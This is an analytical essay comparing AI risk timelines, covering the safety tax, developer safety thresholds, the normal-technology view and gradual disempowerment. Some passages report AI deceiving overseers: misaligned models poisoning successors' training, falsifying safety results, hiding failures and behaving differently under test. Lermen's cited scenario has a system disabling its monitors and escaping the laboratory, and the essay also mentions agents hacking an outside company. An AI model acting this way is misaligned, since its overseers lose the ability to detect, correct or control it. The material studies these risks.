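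### Where the safety tax peaks

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt used a related argument to estimate when AI will be hardest to make safe. *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes how the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make a system of a given power safe, can change as a technology becomes more powerful. In a follow-up post about AI, he argued that the tax, meaning the effort needed to avoid an existential catastrophe, is low for early human-level systems, highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and lower again after that.

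He thought the tax would be low at first because systems about as intelligent as people have few ways to cause such a catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base. Criminal gangs might help them, but it isn't clear that such an alliance would do better than criminals who used AI for their own purposes. The systems would also struggle to set up their own leading AI laboratory, which would take enormous computing power and a large organisation that nobody noticed. They could instead stay hidden inside an existing laboratory and steer its work, but its staff would be looking for this and could shut them down, so the systems would have to know far more than the staff.

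Cotton-Barratt placed the peak later because more capable systems could do much more damage and because different kinds of research might by then advance at very different speeds. He argued that before superintelligence, people automate every field at roughly human speed, so none can get too far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and progress in each would depend mostly on how much computing power people gave that field. In between, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and much weaker at others. Safety research could get ahead, but he thought capability research was more likely to because it has better metrics. He also suspected that good safety research takes philosophical judgement that capability research doesn't need.

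He expected the tax to fall later as people and AI systems worked out general methods for building safe minds, perhaps including designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision. The dangers of particular approaches would also be better known by then, making it easier for rivals to agree on precautions. He acknowledged that a new kind of AI could make many of the old methods obsolete, and said he was not very confident in the whole picture.

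Parts of this argument fit the two-phase division well, since the peak would probably fall in the second phase if there is one. But Cotton-Barratt made the tax depend on how capable AI is, so gradual progress could also produce a peak, spread over more years. He did not compare misalignment with misuse, so his argument is not evidence that misuse comes first. His account of the early period also relies on laboratories looking carefully for misaligned systems, and other AI systems now do nearly all of that looking.

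A high risk does not imply a high safety tax. Redwood Research's figure of 25 percent at full automation is for a company that makes almost no special effort, and a system that is very dangerous under those conditions could still be fairly cheap to make safe. The cost could also fall on only a small part of a developer's work. Ozzie Gooen proposed in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) that developers reserve expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If one task in a hundred cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the total cost would rise by only 9 percent. This works only if developers can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous, which may be hard in automated AI research because a routine-looking change to training data could affect every later system.

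### Four levels of AI and their risks

*Four Phases of AGI*, a 2024 forum post, comes closer to a full timetable of risks. It divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of mental tasks, into four levels of capability and assigns different dangers to each.

| Level | Who would win a struggle between people and AI | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
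| Below human | People | Bias, false information and toxic language; misuse for disinformation, fraud and weapons |
| Human | Probably people | Lost jobs, dependence on AI and concentration of power; AI may begin to automate its own development |
| Moderately superhuman | Uncertain | Loss of control |
| Superintelligent | AI | Domination by AI, by means that are hard to predict |

In this scheme, misuse comes first, then concentration of power, then loss of control. The example given for concentration of power is a company or government that doubles its effective workforce within weeks. This requires AI that can replace staff, which is more capable than the AI a criminal needs for a convincing fraud but less capable than an AI that could overpower humanity. Chan and colleagues describe a related danger, that automating the work of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation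 a leader needs to seize power. Such a seizure would be misuse, so not all misuse belongs in the first stage.

The levels also differ from the two phases. The first three are bands of capability, and the author defines the fourth by who would win a struggle. On this account, a fast takeoff means that AI spends little time at the moderately superhuman level. The author sketched a possible future in which that level lasts from 2028 to 2035. A commenter expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in 5 to 20 months. At that speed, lost jobs, concentrated power and loss of control would all arrive at almost the same time, and their order would matter little.

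Another commenter doubted that "human-level" would be a useful category once AI got close to it. The skills of AI systems are so uneven that one system might pose risks from several levels at once. The post organises the possibilities without giving probabilities for the risks.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Several leading AI companies have written frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when its systems reach them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 survey of possible disasters, notes that many of these frameworks consider catastrophic misuse, and gives cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as two frequent examples. The survey treats catastrophic misalignment and the concentration of power as separate families of disaster, which may overlap with misuse.

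The frameworks treat AI research as a different kind of danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each had a "High" level, at which a system could make known routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, at which it could open up new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a test for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company has announced that it may soon meet this test.

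Thresholds for weapons and hacking mostly concern what a person could do with a system, while a threshold for AI research concerns AI progress itself, so it is more like a warning that the second phase is near. Crossing it could increase the risk of misalignment but could also lead to new weapons sooner.

The frameworks separate the risks much as the two-phase division does, with weapons and AI research in different categories. But they do not commit developers to a view on whether misuse or misalignment will come first, or whether both will arrive together. A company responds to whichever threshold its systems reach first.

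Developers have also been less precise about when automated AI research becomes dangerous than about other risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much research their AI systems do, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither had set values at which those measures would trigger limits. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for some decisions as automation increases, but has not yet said which ones. Part of the reason may be that limits on automated AI research are hard to define. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line for it, and one said that a more concrete line would be less relevant to the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent.

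## The view that both phases carry both risks

Someone can expect a sharp jump in AI progress without expecting one set of risks to replace another when it happens. During the first phase, developers build the systems that will later automate AI research, so a flaw in those systems could spread to later ones. A jump would also give criminals, armies and rulers far stronger tools within months. Misalignment would then already be a danger before the jump, and misuse and structural harm would still be dangers after it.

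### How a flaw could reach later systems

An AI system that does research on its successor can influence what the successor learns. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of the next ones if human oversight is inadequate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describes how this could happen. A misaligned system could write training data that passes its own aims to the next model. It could falsify the results of safety experiments or insert bugs into their code. Where developers use one AI model to grade another's behaviour, the grader could fail to report harm.

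Clymer and colleagues expect these dangers by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define that point as when giving up its AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Progress might not have sped up much by then, so the sabotage could begin in the first phase.

They set a separate threshold for AI agents that could quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help. They accept that nobody may ever build such agents, but they worry that if somebody does, governments will not keep up and thieves will steal the systems. This nearly reverses the two-phase division, because it puts misalignment early and misuse late. The reversal isn't complete, because they think rogue employees could also do harm at the first threshold and AI systems could copy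 themselves out of a company at the second.

An AI can also pass on a flaw without intending sabotage. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, uses the term "risk inheritance" for learned changes that survive later training or reach successors through the data a model generates. Such a change may be spread across a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so engineers can't find and correct it as they would a faulty line of code.

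Some experimental evidence supports this. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models that looked safe became less safe over successive rounds of training on their own output, a method called self-distillation, even though the process started from safe output. The result covers only two families of models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause. They have not yet studied AI agents that improve themselves in other ways. Even so, a developer who checked only the first model in the series would have missed the problem.

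Checking each model once may not be enough either, because a system that improves itself can change its own safeguards, for instance by relaxing the standard that a new version has to meet. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that developers must check their guarantees again once a version starts to select its successors. Mathematicians have shown that some self-modifying agents would keep their goals, but these results cover only idealised agents under stated conditions.

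On the other hand, each new generation gives developers another chance to remove a flaw. Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious one. If nobody removes these flaws, the chance that the tenth generation has one is about 40 percent. If retraining removes an existing flaw half the time, the chance levels off at just under 10 percent. Ten generations might take many years in the first phase, but only one or two years after a jump. Developers' ability to find inherited flaws would therefore matter much more after a jump.

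People can also plant flaws on purpose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, describes how an attacker's changes to a self-improving system could spread to its descendants after the attacker has gone. Misuse in the first phase could therefore cause harm in the second.

### Why developers might miss a flaw

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that people will be able to read almost none of what automated researchers produce. He imagines 10,000 AI agents that each generate 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every seven months, that share falls to about one in a million by 2030.

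The estimate matters mostly because it implies that people will depend on AI overseers, which Lermen doubts will be reliable. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but models don't always write down what drives their answers, and researchers are developing models that reason without words. AI agents told to make research more efficient might adopt such methods themselves. People also tend to stop double-checking an automated process after it has been right a few times. Better AI overseers would help, but building a trustworthy one is an unsolved alignment problem.

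Safety tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Lermen cites figures that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. In behavioural audits, the model's output mentioned the test about 1 percent of the time, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly when researchers suppressed the internal signal, so ordinary tests would make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Lermen also cites a 2025 study that found no worrying levels of stealth or situational awareness in the leading models of the time.

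Today a developer who discovers a flaw can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen calls an alignment failure "unrecoverable" if the system is capable enough to block all of these. In his example, a misaligned system starts inside the laboratory, where it disables its monitors and feeds researchers false data that understates progress in capabilities and overstates progress in alignment. It then acquires money, rents computers elsewhere and interferes with rival laboratories. Finally, it uses robots to take over power supplies and data centres, and releases an engineered virus.

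Lermen says AI systems have already done some of the early steps in isolation, such as copying themselves to other servers in controlled tests, but that the last steps need abilities current systems lack. He also assumes that the system is misaligned and much more capable than its developers realise, so his sketch shows why an undetected flaw could be so harmful but gives no reason to think one is likely.

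### A story in which one model trains the next

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which each AI model helps to make the next. A fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, develops Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research. OpenBrain trains it to follow a written list of goals and rules. The model seems to be following them so far, but the company has no way to check whether the training worked. Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed a task.

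OpenBrain uses Agent-1 anyway, because it speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 percent. By January 2027 in the scenario, Agent-1 is helping to train Agent-2. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day on data generated by the previous day's version, so a flaw in one version could reach the next within a day. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Since algorithms account for about half of AI progress, total progress would be only about twice as fast, and people still manage the teams of AI agents. Flaws could therefore pass from one model to the next before any explosion begins. Two generations later, Agent-4 tries to align its successor to itself.

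Other dangers arise in the same period. Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, and the government has only OpenBrain's assurance that it will refuse. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal one of OpenBrain's models, which could speed up China's own research by nearly half. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the team can't tell whether it would try. Misuse, an arms race and possible misalignment overlap, and all result from the decision to build a system that is good at research.

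The scenario shows that these steps can fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. *AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures and says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thought a specific hypothesis could be useful even if it was unlikely to come true.

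### How a jump could make other risks worse

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could raise the risks of advanced AI in three ways: capabilities could outpace society's ability to respond, people could lose oversight of AI systems, and checks on power could fail. Only the loss of oversight is mainly about misalignment.

In an explosion, AI capabilities could outpace society. Biological and cyber attacks, job losses and loss of control could come years earlier, leaving governments less time to prepare and to agree with each other to slow down or give up a dangerous technology. If a country needs two years to build up its defences against a new kind of weapon, and AI progress becomes ten times as fast, AI will advance in those two years as much as it would in 20 at the present pace.

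MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining that all the changes of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years, while people still thought and negotiated at their old speed. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the compressed decade to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

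Defence suffers most where it depends on physical work. People must make vaccines and give them to each recipient, for example, while a virus spreads by itself. Attackers also need laboratory work, which AI may not speed up much, but they have to produce a virus only once, whereas defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people. Chan and colleagues add that attackers' advantage would be larger if AI became good at biology before developers had adequate safeguards against misuse. Even in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up defence as well as attack, organisations that rely on human procedures may be slow to repair their systems.

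People lose track of AI research as they hand it over to AI systems, and Chan and colleagues say recent generations of these systems have also become harder to oversee. They fear that more capable systems could act outside their developers' computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and form networks that people could not easily shut down. Losing oversight would also help people who misuse AI. Clymer and colleagues warn that automation could make misuse and accidents, as well as misalignment, harder to identify. An employee who secretly set a company's AI agents to design a weapon would be much harder to catch if nobody understood what most of the agents were doing.

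Courts, rival companies and neighbouring states can't restrain an actor that can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them all. Chan and colleagues therefore worry about anyone who gains a large lead in AI, whether a state or a few insiders who could use AI to persuade key officials.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how an economic lead could also grow without any further advantage. Suppose the economies of two countries both follow the curve e^(t²), on which growth keeps speeding up, and one country is one period ahead. Its economy is 2.7 times as large at first, about 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times after two. In this toy example, the leader does not have to attack anyone or break any rule. The resulting imbalance would be a structural harm even if the leader never misused its power.

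Chan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is certain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even very capable systems might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, and its spread to many actors could help preserve checks on power.

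Wider access also makes AI easier to misuse. Clymer and colleagues point out that a stolen system that can improve itself may keep getting more dangerous, because the thief would no longer need a team of skilled researchers to build on it. They accept that the spread of AI could strengthen defences and prevent one group from holding too much power, but they recommend caution until societies can withstand catastrophic attacks. After a jump, a serious danger besides misalignment would therefore remain, either misuse if access spread or concentrated power if it stayed narrow.

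### Challenges other than AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion could produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They expect it to raise a range of "grand challenges", including AI takeover. The table's last column sorts these challenges by the four kinds of risk, a classification MacAskill and Moorhouse do not use.

| Challenge | Example | Closest kind of risk |
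|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems disempower the people who try to control them | Misalignment |
| Highly destructive technology | Engineered diseases, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals | Misuse and structural |
| Concentration of power | A ruler commands an automated army that never refuses orders | Misuse |
| Locked-in values | A regime keeps copying the same loyal AI officials | Misuse and structural |
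| AI agents and digital minds | Society mistreats conscious AI systems, or grants rights that make a takeover easier | Structural |
| Space | The first country to exploit resources beyond Earth becomes unassailable | Structural |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety overtake those that don't | Structural |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for any falsehood, or people stop listening to good advice | Misuse and structural |

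MacAskill and Moorhouse add the challenge of sharing the new wealth and problems nobody has thought of yet. Many of these challenges are not about the design of AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution had little to do with how people built steam engines. Lethal drones are one such challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. If AI made such drones possible, governments would have to deal with them even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted.

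The length of the list is weak evidence of how the dangers compare in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse count something as a grand challenge if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent of the difference in value between extinction and the best possible outcome, so a problem can qualify and still matter far less than an AI takeover.

### Using AI to seize power

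Even dictators depend on other people to fight for them and run the state, and those people can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup. The danger is greatest if AI systems become better than top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A leader could then make an AI workforce loyal only to himself, give systems a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect, or keep the most useful capabilities for a small group.

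Exclusive access to the most advanced AI would be more valuable after an intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months could be enough to overwhelm everyone else. Misuse by whoever has that access would therefore become more dangerous.

Secret loyalties are partly misuse and partly misalignment. A system that secretly obeys one executive is misaligned from the point of view of its users and its other developers, because it pursues aims they did not intend. It is also a case of misuse, because the executive gave it those aims deliberately. If the system helped to train its successors, they might inherit the loyalty.

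A successful coup could also make an AI takeover easier. Someone who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would have to trust those systems with control of the army, and would have removed many of the people who could stop the systems if they were misaligned.

### Whether a takeover would make the other problems irrelevant

Some people accept the whole list of challenges but still think misalignment is the main risk in the second phase. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve those problems if people asked it to. On this view, alignment is the only problem people have to solve beforehand.

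The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because a takeover makes other problems irrelevant only in the futures where it happens. If the chance of a takeover were 25 percent, the other problems would still matter in 75 percent of futures. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second half, the claim that aligned AI would solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. They see little value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion. But other problems will arise before superintelligence can help. People who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company, and they would then also control any superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI systems could surely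 seize power more easily by helping willing people who already have some power than by acting alone.

Some opportunities will also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to accept that deal.

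Aligned AI helps only the people who have access to it and choose to listen to it. Governments may be slow to approve it for sensitive work, a small group might keep it for themselves, and politicians could prefer AI advisers that flatter them. Alignment alone also doesn't settle whose aims an AI system serves, so it would not prevent a superintelligence from faithfully obeying a dictator.

These replies show that the other problems deserve attention before superintelligence arrives, but not that those problems are as large as misalignment. Suppose again that the chance of an AI takeover is 25 percent, and that in the remaining futures there is a 10 percent chance that a small group permanently seizes power. The overall chance of a human seizure is then 7.5 percent, so misalignment is the larger danger if the two outcomes are equally bad. For human seizure to be the larger danger, its chance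 in the remaining futures would have to be above one in three. With a takeover risk of 5 percent, it would need to be only a little above one in twenty. The dispute over which danger dominates the second phase therefore depends largely on how likely a takeover is, and on whether permanent rule by a few people would be nearly as bad.

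## The view that progress stays gradual

Some researchers expect AI to keep improving gradually, with no fast second phase. They think it may change society as much as electricity did, but that people will direct the process and have decades to adapt. If they are right, the risks will not divide into two phases. But other researchers argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy and the state through ordinary competition, even if AI never leaps ahead and no AI system tries to take over.

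### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for gradual progress is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave out military AI.

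They separate four processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the world.

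Products develop slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. But the process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. Testing can also mislead. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

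Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These survey figures are now two years old, so they are better evidence of the gap between trying a technology and relying on it than of present use. Even Davidson, who expects a jump, thought use would lag behind capability, though by years and not decades.

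Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about the speed of invention. They accept that AI might speed up AI research without limit, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress, because AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected others, as they did with neural networks for decades. They point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. In any case, they think invention matters less than it seems, because most benefits and risks come from deploying AI.

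This argument is weakest for an AI company's own research. A company can use a new system on its own code without a regulator's approval or a customer's consent, and it already employs the people best able to reorganise the work around the system. Harm can also begin inside the company, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any outside business having to adopt them. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could change inside a laboratory.

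### What the view implies for risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle the question. The 2 percent chance that astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 of hitting the Earth was speculative in this sense, because further measurements could show whether it would, whereas the chance of nuclear war depends on events that nobody can measure in advance. They argue that a company would not give an AI system important decisions until the system had done well at minor ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never reach a position of power.

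A deceptive system might pass those early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside the system, use other AI to detect lies and rely on defences outside it. This answer is weaker if AI research speeds up sharply, because developers would have less time to discover that their tests had failed.

They also expect people to remain essential. As AI takes over more tasks, they think more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform people who use AI tools, except at a few tasks that depend on speed. They predict that it won't be much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give a small bonus to charity wouldn't be much evidence that AI can get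 people to act against their interests, they think, since people often give voluntarily.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and a weaker free press matter far more than catastrophic ones. It cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which crowded people into cities with harsh working conditions. Systemic harm would thus be the main danger indefinitely, though the paper describes it as unlikely to threaten human existence.

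Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, or preparing society to absorb harm wherever it comes from, over nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. It would also make many businesses depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. Nonproliferation is attractive to people who fear a jump, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

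Many resilience measures would help whether or not AI progress jumps, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger computer security. Others, such as open release of models and competition between developers, spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. This would work only if governments changed course before a jump, because nobody can recall an openly released model.

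Slow adoption does not protect people from misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's account of jobs but not of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of reorganising a company. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

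Kapoor and Narayanan use software testing as an example. Tools that search programs for security flaws have long worked at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The change wasn't painless, and in the internet's early years teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and think restricting access to the best systems may help for a short time. So even on their view, governments should worry about misuse now.

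### How the view has changed on self-improvement

Narayanan has become more cautious in his claims about AI that improves itself. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, earlier quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement would still follow the usual patterns of technology. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

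Narayanan still thinks that automating every research task would not cause one. Commenting on figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, he pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the essential but hard-to-define work in between, which would limit the pace of progress. He considers this limit good because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. He thinks human control could break down in "full RSI", a closed loop without people, and that regulators should target this loop rather than the computing power used to train a model.

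Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, makes a similar argument. The writer supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight, but worries that fear of such control could lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI.

With this condition, the normal-technology view describes the first phase and leaves open whether a second will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. One such middle ground would be a future in which AI is a normal technology until AI systems take full control of AI research.

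Critics also dispute that progress will stay gradual. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the original essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without aligning it. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The second objection matters more for how the risks divide between the two phases, because someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next ten years and still expect a jump afterwards.

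### Growth from the whole economy

Another argument for gradual progress is economic. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), argue that research explains only a modest part of past economic growth. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment. If output per worker grows by 2 percent a year and research accounts for a fifth of that, AI that made research contribute five times as much would raise growth to only 3.6 percent. Automating ordinary work across the economy could add far more.

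Erdil and Barnett also think researchers' jobs are harder to automate than they look. Besides solving well-defined problems, researchers run equipment, manage people and keep long projects on track. AI that could do all of this could also do many other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect it to spread through the economy before or while it automates research. People would then see the change coming, in rising output and falling demand for some kinds of labour.

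This is a stronger argument about the source of profits than about the source of danger. AI research makes up a tiny part of the economy, so automating it could produce very dangerous systems while hardly changing national output. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to automate AI research early.

Researchers and commentators also disagree about whether automated AI research would speed up enough to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback loop from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now. He admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes similar work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources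 than the last. On the other side, the evaluation group METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as before.

Even if Naam is right, progress could be fast enough to produce dangerous systems. The blogger who published his essay expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most things soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. Misalignment could then become a serious danger without a fast second phase, although people would have more time to notice it.

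Broad growth might also come before a jump. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts a "silent" intelligence explosion, which surprises a world much like today's, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI drives growth in many industries for some time before an explosion. In a turbocharged economy, people could learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents, and a richer society might spend more on safety. But governments could also enter the explosion weakened by unemployment, extreme inequality or wars over new technology. Structural harm in the first phase could therefore leave people less able to deal with misalignment in the second.

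### How people could lose control gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor think structural harm from gradual progress is unlikely to be existential. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues disagree in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need human work and thought to function. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, voting and buying may not be enough to keep these systems serving people.

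Companies now need workers, and workers spend their wages on what companies make, so production roughly follows what people want. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, companies replace their workers, and any company that refuses loses business to its rivals. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and so does people's share of spending. More of the economy supplies data centres, machines and other companies. Shareholders would still receive income, but they might leave investment decisions to AI systems because those systems make better ones.

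This doesn't require any acceleration in AI. If the AI-run part of an economy starts at 1 percent of output and grows by a steady 20 percent a year while the rest grows by a steady 2 percent, it makes up about 21 percent of output after 20 years, 57 percent after 30 and 87 percent after 40.

In culture, people have always created and passed on stories, beliefs and customs. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out with those people. If AI systems write most of what people read and become their companions and advisers, ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that produce them. Those ideas could also change faster than people can judge their effects. A society might accept giving up its influence, or even regard human decision-making as irresponsible.

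The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so they can put pressure on it by striking, refusing orders or rebelling. A government funded by oil already needs its taxpayers less than one funded by income tax. If a government collected most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI officials and police, it could function without its citizens' cooperation. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to fear the voters. Citizens could lose influence in this way without anyone planning it, whereas in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, somebody deliberately takes advantage of the state's reduced need for people to seize power.

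Kulveit and colleagues expect each of these losses to make the others worse. Companies with more money can spend more on influencing politics and public opinion. A state that depends on those companies has less reason to restrain them, and a public that relies on AI for information is less likely to demand that it do so. People might eventually be unable to change course, or even to secure the land, energy and food they need. Kulveit and colleagues count such permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

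The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She distinguishes this from decisive catastrophes, such as an overt takeover by uncontrollable superintelligence. The smaller harms might include cyberattacks, manipulation, surveillance and lost trust in institutions, so misuse plays a larger part in her account than in that of Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their concerns roughly match her accumulative type, but say her account still depends heavily on hostile actors, whereas they worry about the present course of capitalism.

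If either account is right, the slow phase may never give way to a fast one. Structural risk could then do permanent damage by itself, so it would be more than a smaller problem that society faces before misalignment arrives.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that people could lose control only if AI systems were misaligned. If every system did what its users wanted, the users could tell it to protect their income, warn them about threats to their influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with the person who operates it isn't enough. A manager might want to keep human workers but replace them because competitors are doing so. An aligned assistant would help the manager do this efficiently, but advising individuals doesn't solve a problem that requires everyone to act together.

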